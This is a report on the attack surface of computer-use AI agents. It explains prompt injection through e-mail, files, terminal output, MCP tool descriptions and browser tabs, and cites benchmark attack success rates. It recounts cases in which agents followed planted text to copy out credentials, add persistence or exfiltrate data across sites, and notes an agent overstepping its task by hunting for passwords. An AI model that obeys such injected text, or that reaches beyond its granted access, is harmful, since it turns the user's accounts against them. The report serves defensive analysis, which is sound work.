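# Security of AI agents that operate computers: attack surface, vendor safeguards and how to check them

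## How an AI agent operates a computer, and why what it reads can redirect it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software on a person's behalf. It looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, and it may also read web pages directly or write small programs that control other programs. The agent is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text piece by piece in response to the text and images it receives. An agent's mistake can be harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent may already have sent a payment by the time the user notices.

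Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company's account of its public beta in late 2024, explains that developers had until then built special tools to fit the model, and that Anthropic now wanted the model to use existing software as a person would. At launch, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer operation on which people usually score 70 to 75%. Computer use has since become an ordinary product feature. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published instructions for developers building such agents, and the three designs work in much the same way.

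### The example: paying a supplier's invoice

Suppose a small firm tells its office agent to find a supplier's invoice in the webmail, save it, pay it on the bank's website and let the supplier know. The job has seven steps:

1. Log in to the webmail.
2. Download the invoice.
3. Save it to the accounts folder.
4. Log in to the bank.
5. Type the payee's details.
6. Submit the payment.
7. E-mail the supplier.

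For this the firm gives the agent a logged-in mail account, a logged-in bank account, access to one folder, and a shell, which is a command line for running programs and handling files. A person could do the whole job without the shell, but agents that operate computers usually have one. The first code sample in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude (copy of 28 October 2026), turns on a command-line tool along with the mouse and keyboard for the task of saving a picture of a cat.

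### One turn of the loop

The model never touches the computer itself. A program that the developer writes stands between the two and passes messages back and forth.

At step 2, the inbox is open. The program sends the model the firm's order, a list of available tools and a screenshot. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the program to act, such as by clicking the left button at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program carries out the click, preferably inside a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine that limits what the agent's actions can affect. It then takes a new screenshot, now showing the supplier's message, and returns it to the model as the result of the call. The model reads the message and requests a click on the attachment, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic calls this the agent loop. By default, no person takes part in it.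 The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action or when the loop reaches a cap set by the developer, which is ten rounds in Anthropic's sample code and twenty in the samples in OpenAI's guide to computer use (copy of 2 October 2026).

Google's *Computer use* (copy of 25 October 2026) describes the same cycle, plus a separate safety system that may mark the requested action as allowed, blocked, or needing confirmation. Confirmation is a pause in which a person must approve the action.

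Every action goes through the developer's program, so the program can refuse an action regardless of the model's reasoning. But a model may request several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch, such as clicking the amount field, typing the sum and pressing Enter. A program that asks for approval once and then runs the whole batch could complete a payment within a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person's approval to check for it before each action.

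The model also sees the screen only as a series of still images, which Anthropic compared in 2024 to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them. Anthropic adds in its 2026 documentation that Claude sometimes continues as if a step had succeeded without checking the result.

### Mouse, page or code

The click at 512, 742 is an example of the most general form of computer use, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI's set has clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and a few others, and Anthropic's has 17 actions. This approach works with any program that appears on a screen, because the model needs only an image of the screen. But the agent has to click in the right place, and Anthropic found in 2024 that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical.

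Browser tools let the model read the page directly. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool* (copy of 28 October 2026), the model can ask for the page's accessibility tree, a structured outline of its links, buttons and fields. Each element in the outline has a reference, so the model can ask to click "ref_2" without finding the button in a screenshot. The reference still works after a layout shift that would make a click by coordinates miss. Where the outline has nothing useful, as with interfaces drawn as an image, the model goes back to screenshots and coordinates. On request, the outline also covers parts of the page outside the visible window, so the model may read text that a user watching the screen does not see.

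The third form is code, which OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, while keeping the mouse-and-keyboard tool as an alternative. The model writes a script, and the developer's program runs it in an isolated environment. The script uses a software library such as PyAutoGUI, which moves the mouse and presses keys, or Playwright, which drives a browser. A single script can contain loops and conditions, for instance to open each message in turn until one has an attachment, which saves many rounds of the agent's loop. But a script is harder for the developer's program to check than a click on "Submit", because its effect can depend on what it encounters while running. OpenAI leaves the developer's own code to enforce limits and apply permission rules at this point.

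Whichever form the developer picks, the model receives the results as input: a screenshot of the supplier's message, the text of a page or the output of a script. Someone other than the user wrote most of that material.

### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that its user did not write as an instruction, such as web pages, e-mails, files and tool results. Prompt injection here means text or images in untrusted content that the model follows as if they were its user's instructions.

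The term "prompt injection" is older than computer-use agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, one day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked the model to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained its own instruction, and the model followed that instead of translating. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might be meant to trick it. Willison traced the weakness to how developers built services on GPT-3, joining their own instructions and the outsider's text into one string.

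In those experiments, a person typed the hostile text directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, which is the one that matters for agents. The attacker has no access to the model and plants text where the model is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page or in an e-mail. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Text on a web page could redirect the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the user could not see that text. They also foresaw a case close to that of the invoice agent, in which a personal assistant reads an attacker's e-mail, looks up private data and sends it out with no person involved.

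Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker may not need to script the attack, because a model given the attacker's goal can work out steps towards it. This observation matters more now than it did then. They based it on qualitative impressions and thought the tendency was likely to grow with more autonomous models. If they are right, anyone who redirects an agent can also use its skill at planning.

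### Why the model does not simply ignore such text

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He starts with SQL injection, an older flaw that many security professionals equate with prompt injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

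A language model has no such separation. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's e-mail are all part of that sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. Hidden text in one CV can lead the model to approve the candidate.

The program can label the material. In Anthropic's version of the agent loop, each result comes back inside a "user" message, in a block that marks it as tool output. But the label is just more input to the model. Training can teach the model to give instructions more weight than material labelled this way, and David C describes such work as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one. In 2022, Willison hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader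 pointed out that one OpenAI model already had them and was still vulnerable to injections, and by April 2023 Willison thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the sort that SQL injection has. This is an expert's judgement about present-day models, and nobody has proved it. Vendors' warnings are consistent with this view. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections and scans tool results for them, but still tells developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in content even when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI's guide has the rule that text on a page cannot grant permission or override the user. That is a sound rule for developers to enforce, but models do not always follow it. Researchers measure how often injections succeed using the attack success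 rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

### The confused deputy

A redirected agent can produce misleading text, as a chatbot can, but it can also use the access its user has given it. In computer security, a program tricked into misusing its access has been called a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept statistics on its own use, so it had permission to write files in its home directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote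 the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for each file. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody added the extra permission. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for one of his own files, so his request could not overwrite the billing file.

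The invoice agent is a deputy of this kind, with more authority than a compiler. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as working inside the user's trusted session, with the login cookies in place and no new identity check between tasks. It adds that the systems the agent connects to cannot reliably tell its actions from the user's. An attacker whose message leads the agent to change the payee therefore doesn't need the firm's bank password. David C puts the maximum damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which here means both accounts, the folder and the shell.

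David C disagrees with Hardy about the cure. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model that receives both masters' words in one stream cannot reliably tell them apart, so he calls it "inherently confusable". He passes on a simple design rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent at step 2, because after reading the supplier's message it could do only what the supplier may do, which does not include paying bills from the firm's account. The task is hard to secure because it needs both an outsider's text and the firm's money in the same run.

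### Hostile content, bad users and plain mistakes

Developers of these agents also plan for harm that doesn't involve prompt injection. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the tests and safeguards for its early browser agent, lists harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections as risks. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists nearly the same risks: misuse by users, unexpected model behaviour, and "prompt injections and scams".

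In an attack through hostile content, an outsider wants the harm and the user is the victim, whereas in a harmful task the user wants the harm, as when an employee tells the agent to pay the employee's own account and record the payment as the supplier's. One defense against harmful tasks is to train the model to refuse them. For a later version of Operator, which ran on its o3 model, OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 1.0 on requests for illicit activities, up from 0.97 for the previous version, while needless refusals fell from 0.3 to 0.13. Such training does little to protect the invoice agent from hostile content, because the firm's request to pay a bill is legitimate.

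A mistake can cause harm that nobody wants. While recording demonstrations in 2024, Anthropic's staff saw Claude accidentally stop a long screen recording and lose the footage. Another time, it left a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Neither mistake did much damage. But the invoice agent could pay the same bill twice if it didn't notice that the first payment had gone through, and OpenAI warned in the Operator card that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Overreach also counts as a mistake. If an agent's bank session expires and it starts searching the disk for a password, it is still pursuing the firm's task, but by means that nobody approved.

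The line between prompt injection and ordinary fraud is not always clear. An invoice with a swapped account number and no instructions to the model is a scam that would also fool many clerks. A model that resisted every injected command would still pay it, because the agent has to take the payee's details from the invoice.

The rest of this report deals mainly with hostile content. It returns to the model's own errors when discussing containment, because a sandbox or a payment limit works the same way whatever led the model to act.

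## Tools, files and the shell: listing what can reach the agent and what it can reach

An agent's attack surface is every channel an attacker can use to influence it, plus the powers the attacker can reach through those channels. A firm can map this before reading any vendor's figures because it already knows most of the necessary facts: which accounts the agent will use, which folders it will open, and who can put things in them.

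### Making the three lists

The map consists of three lists: the channels by which outsiders' content enters, the powers the agent holds, and the ways data can leave.

The list of channels should include every source that the agent can read and an outsider can write, even in part. Webmail belongs on it because anyone who knows the address can send a message. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) also gives customer support tickets and issue trackers as examples. These are internal systems, but much of their text comes from customers. The list should also include file names, program output, the descriptions of connected tools, and files that the agent saved earlier, since a saved invoice still contains the supplier's text.

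The list of powers should record what each login allows, which is usually far more than the task needs. To find one invoice, the office agent gets access to the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages for other services. What an agent can reach also depends on the machine it uses. OpenAI, in its guide to agent security for enterprises, advises organisations to consider where an agent runs and what it can access. A shell on the accountant's own laptop can reach everything the accountant can open, far more than it could reach on an empty virtual machine.

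The ways data can leave are the easiest to undercount. E-mail is an obvious one, but any tool that can request a web address is another, because the address can contain stolen text. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough. For each route, the list should record who chooses the destination. An agent that can e-mail only the suppliers on file can send data to far fewer recipients than one that can e-mail anybody.

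The next step is to read the lists together for the whole session, rather than tool by tool. What the model has read stays in its context, so a sentence in the e-mail from step 2 can still affect the payment at step 6.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. For example, an agent that reads no text from outsiders never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that can't communicate externally can't send the attacker the data it finds.

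He advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction and a 95% success rate is unacceptable in web security. He also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. A company can do that when it controls the whole product, but a firm that connects one maker's mail tool to another maker's file tool has to block such routes itself.

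Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It gives an agent three possible properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these three within a session. An agent that needs all three should not work without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check on them.

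Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads a spam message and follows its instructions to forward the inbox to the attacker. The developer can fix this by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no sensitive data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The two rules differ most in what they count as harm. The trifecta is about stolen data, so it would miss the worst attack on the invoice agent, an e-mail that gets the agent to pay the firm's money into a different account without leaking any private data. Meta's property C covers this attack because a payment changes state, as does deleting a file or changing a setting.

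They also differ over human approval. Meta permits all three properties if a person supervises, but Willison's advice to end users makes no such exception. Meta concedes that a user may blindly click through a warning, so the safety of its exception depends on how closely the person pays attention.

A weakness of the Rule of Two is that it seems to promise that any two properties are harmless together. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule in which every pair is labeled "Safe". Meta claims only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can edit a shared folder might delete the folder's contents, even if it never sees a secret. The rule catches this only if somebody has counted the folder as a sensitive system. It is safer to count anything the firm would not want to lose.

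Meta's definition of "session" also leaves a gap. It means a fresh context window, with nothing left over from earlier reading, but if the agent saves an outsider's invoice in one session and opens it in the next, the outsider's text comes back in. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For instance, it can browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. That works if the developer's program enforces the switch and the model cannot undo it.

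Neither rule stops ordinary fraud, such as the invoice with a swapped account number. Accepting mail only from known suppliers doesn't help if a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs.

### The map for the invoice agent

The table applies the lists to the four things the firm has given its agent. The last column marks where content from outsiders is combined with access to sensitive data or systems and a way to send data out or change state.

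| Access | Outsiders' content that enters | Powers | Ways out | Dangerous combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmail | Messages and attachments from anyone | Search, read and delete all mail, including password resets | E-mail to any address | Yes, on its own |
| Accounts folder | Saved invoices and their file names | Read, change and delete other suppliers' records | None | Yes: files can mislead the agent into changing records, and webmail or the shell can carry data out |
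| Bank website | Payment references that payers write | See balances, add payees, pay | Payments and the text in them | Yes, though the outsider controls only a short text |
| Shell | Program output and downloaded software | Open or change whatever the signed-in user can | Any network connection | Yes, on its own |

Every row has a mark, which is common for an agent that does useful office work. The most serious pairing is webmail with the bank, because almost anyone can send a message to the inbox and the bank account holds the money. Webmail with the shell is nearly as serious, because it gives a stranger's message a path to the whole machine.

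The map also shows which changes would be easy to make. The firm can remove the agent's shell access, because the task doesn't require it. It can limit outgoing mail to suppliers on file and give the agent a mailbox that receives only invoices. Under Meta's rule, a person would still have to approve the payment. That person should check the account number against the firm's own record of the supplier, not against the invoice, because a fraudster would have changed the number on the invoice.

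The agent reaches the bank and the webmail through logged-in browser sessions, which have their own risks. An attack can also come through files, connected tools or the shell, without any web page.

### Files and terminal output

A supplier who sends an invoice controls the file's name as well as its visible text. An archive such as a ZIP file can contain many files, and the sender controls the name and contents of each. Configuration files are also a risk because an agent reads them to learn how to run a job, so an instruction planted there looks legitimate.

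Terminal output, the text a program prints in the shell, is easy to trust too much. When the agent runs a program on a downloaded file, the program may print part of the file, either directly or in an error message. Text written by an outsider then reaches the model as the output of the agent's own command.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often agents follow instructions planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The researchers wrote 56 attacks for it. Its 40 long tasks include fixing bugs, organising files, setting up software and writing technical documentation. The agent works in an isolated container, and its only tool is the shell, to which it sends one command per turn.

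They also tracked twelve surfaces from which the agent could read during a run. These include files, terminal output, logs, error messages, network responses and files the agent had produced. Some of the planted text was in place before the run began, and some appeared only while programs were running.

The attacks aimed to cause five kinds of harm: leaking data, altering data, gaining extra privileges, corrupting the system or its safeguards, and bringing in malicious software. A language model judged from the record of each run whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Merely noticing or quoting the text did not count. A separate automatic check looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential or a file sent out.

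Over 26,220 attacked runs with no added defence, the average success rate across 19 models was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the automatic check. The models differed widely:

| Model | Success by judge (%) | Success by automatic check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2 | 18.5 |
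| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 |

The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence of robustness. In the same table, GPT-5 did the users' tasks far better than GPT-5 Nano but also followed planted instructions about three times as often, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

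In the attacked runs, GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate first step, carried it out, and then finished the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of these runs, so a firm that checked only whether the invoice was paid would usually see nothing wrong.

In one run, a user asked an agent running GPT-4o mini to remove insecure cryptography from a software project. The output of the agent's first command contained a false notice of a required security check. The agent accepted the notice, opened the file holding the user's cloud credentials, copied them into a project file, and resumed the task. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a planted request in a sample data file, recognised it as attempted manipulation, and continued writing documentation. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

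Nguyen and colleagues break their results down by model and by task, not by surface, so they don't rank file names against archives or terminal output. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task, 49.9% on a file-organising task and 49.1% on one security task, but only 4.6% on an image-processing task. In all five high-rate tasks that the researchers examined more closely, the instructions required the agent to read certain material, and the planted text fitted the work plausibly. The researchers had no matching set of low-rate tasks for comparison, so they can't show that these features caused the high rates. Still, filing invoices is more like the file-organising task than the image-processing one.

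A buyer should not assume these percentages apply to a finished product. The researchers reran 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 22.4% succeeded again, so the program around the model makes a large difference even when the model stays the same.

Other features of the test could make the rates too low. The attacks were written in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing how a particular model responded, as a determined attacker would. In a sample of 219 runs checked by hand, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 cases in which human readers saw the agent comply, although the researchers had deliberately filled part of that sample with disputed cases. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI now recommends to developers.

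INFUSE also tested defences on a smaller set of tasks, chosen because attacks on them often succeeded. Telling the model to follow only the user's original request, and repeating this after every result, cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two classifiers, separate models that scan inputs for attacks, left it at about 44%. The reminder is easy to add and evidently worth having, but about one attack in seven still succeeded, even though the attackers weren't adapting to it.

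### Connected tools

Many agents reach other services through connected tools rather than the screen. The firm might connect its agent directly to an accounting program. The usual way to do this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools and data. TechInformed reports that Anthropic, which has since donated the protocol to a foundation, said ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were among the products using it. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

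An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client inside the agent's software connects to the server and requests a list of them. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool takes. The client gives this list to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model.

Whoever runs the server therefore supplies both the tool's description and its results. A malicious description can mislead the model before it uses the tool. Results can carry an attack even when the operator is honest, for example when a mail tool returns a hostile e-mail.

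Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, describes a way around the user's approval. A tool works as advertised for days or weeks, then its server starts sending a different description with hidden instructions, without the user installing an update. The client loads the new description without asking again, and the model follows the instructions and sends out a private key during normal work. This is a scenario with no measured rate. INFUSE doesn't provide one either, because its agent had only the shell and no external list of tools. Its figures for terminal output are closer to the case of hostile tool results, since the shell tool returns terminal output.

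The protocol's rules on consent are softer than they first appear. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, uses "SHOULD" for nearly all of them. In such standards, "MUST" marks a requirement, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Under the specification:

- There SHOULD always be a person able to deny a tool call.
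- Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, and show when it uses one.
- Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them.
- Clients MUST treat annotations, which describe a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Showing the inputs is the most useful of these for the invoice agent. A person who sees an e-mail's recipient and text before it goes out may notice that the agent is sending bank details to a stranger, which they couldn't tell from a prompt that gives only the name of the mail tool.

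An agent can fully support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and still call tools without asking anyone, so the label "MCP-compatible" is not evidence that a person will see a request before it runs. The protocol's overview, in a draft copied on 14 July 2026, does say that hosts, the applications that contain the model, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the protocol treats "must" as a formal requirement only when it is in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The same page also says that the protocol cannot enforce its principles of consent and tool safety.

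The July specification covers changed tool descriptions only briefly. A server that has declared that it reports changes to its tool list should notify the clients subscribed to those changes. The tools page does not require the client to then show the user the new description or ask for approval again. A firm can ask the vendor whether its product does either.

The July release lets a tool pause mid-call to request a confirmation or a missing detail from the user. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before a new project incurs a cost or a query deletes data. It is a good safeguard against an agent's mistakes but not against a dishonest server, because the server controls when the user is asked.

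Some attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) exploit missing consent without misleading the model. MCP's *Security Best Practices* (copy of 11 August 2026) describes one, a modern form of Hardy's confused deputy. A server connects many clients to an outside service, using one fixed identity for all of them. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent screen for later requests, even one from an attacker's client. The attacker then gets access in the user's name. The guidance requires the server to record approval separately for each client.

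There are other flaws as well. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) divides MCP threats into twelve categories. One is the failure to keep instructions separate from data. Others are older problems, such as weak authentication and missing access control. A firm with good general security practice can fix many of the older problems, but it will still face the confusion of instructions with data.

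A 2025 case shows that a single connection can contain the whole trifecta. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software code, offers its own MCP server. An agent using it could read the user's private code as well as public issues, which are reports that anybody can file. It could then create a pull request, a proposed change to a project, that exposed the private code. Willison used this example because one official connection provided the attacker's text, the private data and a way to send it out, without the user combining tools in a risky way.

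### The shell and packages

The shell makes a misread document more dangerous because commands run with the rights of the signed-in user. The operating system checks only whether that user is allowed to perform the action, which is usually the case. Limiting the invoice agent to one accounts folder also gives little protection if its shell can open the rest of the disk.

The damage can also outlast the session. Some attacks in INFUSE tried to add the attacker's login key, run the attacker's program whenever a shell opens, or schedule a program to run every minute. The model follows such instructions only some of the time, but once one of these attacks succeeds, the attacker no longer needs the agent. Ordinary software continues the attack even after the agent is closed.

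Installing a package, which is ready-made software that a program downloads and uses, can immediately run a stranger's code. Agents that write or repair software routinely install packages. An attacker can plant a line in a project's documentation that lists a malicious package as a requirement or points the installer to a source the attacker controls. On the INFUSE task of setting up a project's packages, attacks succeeded in 47.9% of runs, counting all kinds of attack. A person reading the agent's commands might not object, because the task called for installing packages.

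Attackers can also use an agent to steal credentials stored on the machine. In late 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. Willison describes it in his collection of posts on the lethal trifecta. The malicious instructions were in an online integration guide, in type one pixel high, so a developer who opened the page would have seen an ordinary guide. Google's Gemini model read the instructions, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a second agent with a browser to send them to a malicious site. There was no check between the secrets in the workspace and the browser, which could send them anywhere.

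Connecting a tool can mean running a program, because some MCP servers run on the user's own machine. The protocol's security guidance warns that these servers have the same privileges as the client. If a product offers to install one with a single click, the guidance requires it to show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The guidance recommends but does not require a sandbox with minimal privileges. Few office workers could judge a long command by reading it, so in a firm, whoever manages the computers should give this approval.

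Nguyen and colleagues tested filters on an agent's shell commands by adapting two published systems, Progent and CaMeL, which derive rules from the user's request and block whatever falls outside them. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success. With Progent, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four other models completed far fewer legitimate tasks. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. The original systems work with structured tool calls, in which a program can check the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. A shell command is free-form text, and many different commands can have the same effect.

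That is a reason to replace the invoice agent's shell with a tool that can only save attachments to the accounts folder. The folder would still receive malicious files, but text in them could no longer cause the agent to run a shell command. A coding agent has to run code, so it needs a sandbox that holds no credentials worth stealing.

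## Browsers: what changes when an agent works in a logged-in session

The invoice agent reaches the webmail and the bank through a browser where the firm has already logged in. When the firm logs in, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The bank treats any request carrying that cookie as the firm's own. The same browser may also be logged in to dozens of other services while it displays pages written by strangers.

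### Two tabs and the same-origin policy

Browsers keep these sites apart with the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is roughly a site's address (strictly, its protocol, host name and port). Suppose the bookkeeper has the bank open in one tab and a malicious page in another. If the malicious page's code tries to read the balance in the bank's tab or copy the bank's cookie, the browser refuses because the code and the data have different origins. The browser also stops the code from reading the bank's page if the malicious page displays it in a frame, a panel that shows content from another address. Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad site could expose a user to attack, whereas people can now safely visit almost any site.

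The policy restrains code, not people. The bookkeeper can read an account number in one tab and type it into another, and an agent that reads the screen and types has the same freedom. An attacker could use that freedom as follows:

1. The agent opens the malicious page during some ordinary task, and the page's text enters the model's context.
2. The text asks for information from the bank's site, and the model follows it as if the user had asked.
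3. The agent opens the bank's site. The browser sends the firm's cookie, and the bank displays the account.
4. The program around the model returns a screenshot or the page's text, so the balance now sits in the same context as the attacker's request.
5. The agent goes back to the malicious page, types the balance into a form and submits it.

When an agent reads two sites, the contents of both enter the model's context, where the browser's same-origin policy doesn't apply. The browser doesn't block this because no code from one origin has accessed another origin's data. An attacker can also use the agent to act on the other site, for instance by submitting a payment form on a bank's site.

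Browsers have another protection called site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues observe in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents often have to work across these boundaries too. The invoice agent, for example, must copy the supplier's account number from the webmail into the bank's form. Banning all such crossings would make the job impossible, so the published defences try to allow some and block others.

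### Strangers' text inside a trusted page

An attack sometimes needs only one tab. The supplier's e-mail appears on the same webmail page, at the same address, as the firm's private messages, so the same-origin policy does not separate them.

In an ordinary browser this does little harm, because the webmail service removes code from incoming messages before displaying them. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that an injected instruction passes this filter because it is plain text with no code to remove. An agent that reads the instruction may then use the user's authority to do what the filter was meant to stop a script from doing. Browsers also rely on a person to see the address bar and decide whether to click, and that safeguard weakens when an agent does the clicking.

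Commercial web pages mix content from different sources even more freely. Iqbal cites earlier research that found third parties, such as advertisers and embedded services, on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 third parties on the thousand most popular sites. Of the elements that third parties had created or changed on the 1,270 real pages he measured, the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% to the site itself. An agent that trusts everything labelled with the site's address would therefore trust a lot of third-party text.

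### What seven browsers let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far products on the market let an agent cross between sites. They ran the experiments by hand in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions on a Mac. They built test pages on separate domains containing simple facts, such as that Alice likes cats. If an agent's answer included a fact from an embedded frame or another tab, the agent had read that content. The researchers also asked the agents to type into pages and follow instructions written there, and checked what the agents remembered from earlier pages.

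| Browser and agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch modes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | No | Yes |
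| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four products could both read across sites and type: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. A successful prompt injection in any of them could collect another site's data and send it out. Copilot in Edge read other sites' tabs without asking, but it didn't fill in forms, so the route in step 5 wasn't available.

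The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas, where they got a page to take data from a frame inside it and a frame to take data from the page around it. Theft by a frame is more worrying because advertisements routinely sit in frames on other people's pages. An advertisement beside an inbox could, in principle, get the agent to copy out the e-mails. Theft by a page is harder because many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them, or load in the frame without the user's login.

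On the other three products, the models declined to follow the page's instructions. The researchers had made only a simple attempt, in which the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed. This is easier for an attacker than a real injection, where the user gives no such instruction. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. That gap does limit what they proved about Atlas, but it doesn't refute their main point that, where an agent can read and type across sites, the protection between the sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injected text.

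When the user clicked a button to summarise a page in Firefox AI Mode, the browser sent the agent the text of the outer page and left out any frames. Clever wording on a page can't make a model reveal content it never received, but it might overcome a model's refusal. The experiments didn't always show whether an agent lacked access to frames or declined to use them, because they recorded what each agent did, not what it was capable of doing. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries. It later stopped, which suggests that the restriction came from the model's training or instructions rather than the browser's design.

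Claude for Chrome had the widest powers. It is a browser extension with permission to read content on every site, and it could run its own code in pages, even inside frames from other sites. The researchers used this to show how one site might forge actions on another, though without a working injection. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots. In their FAQ dated 15 April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for Chrome.

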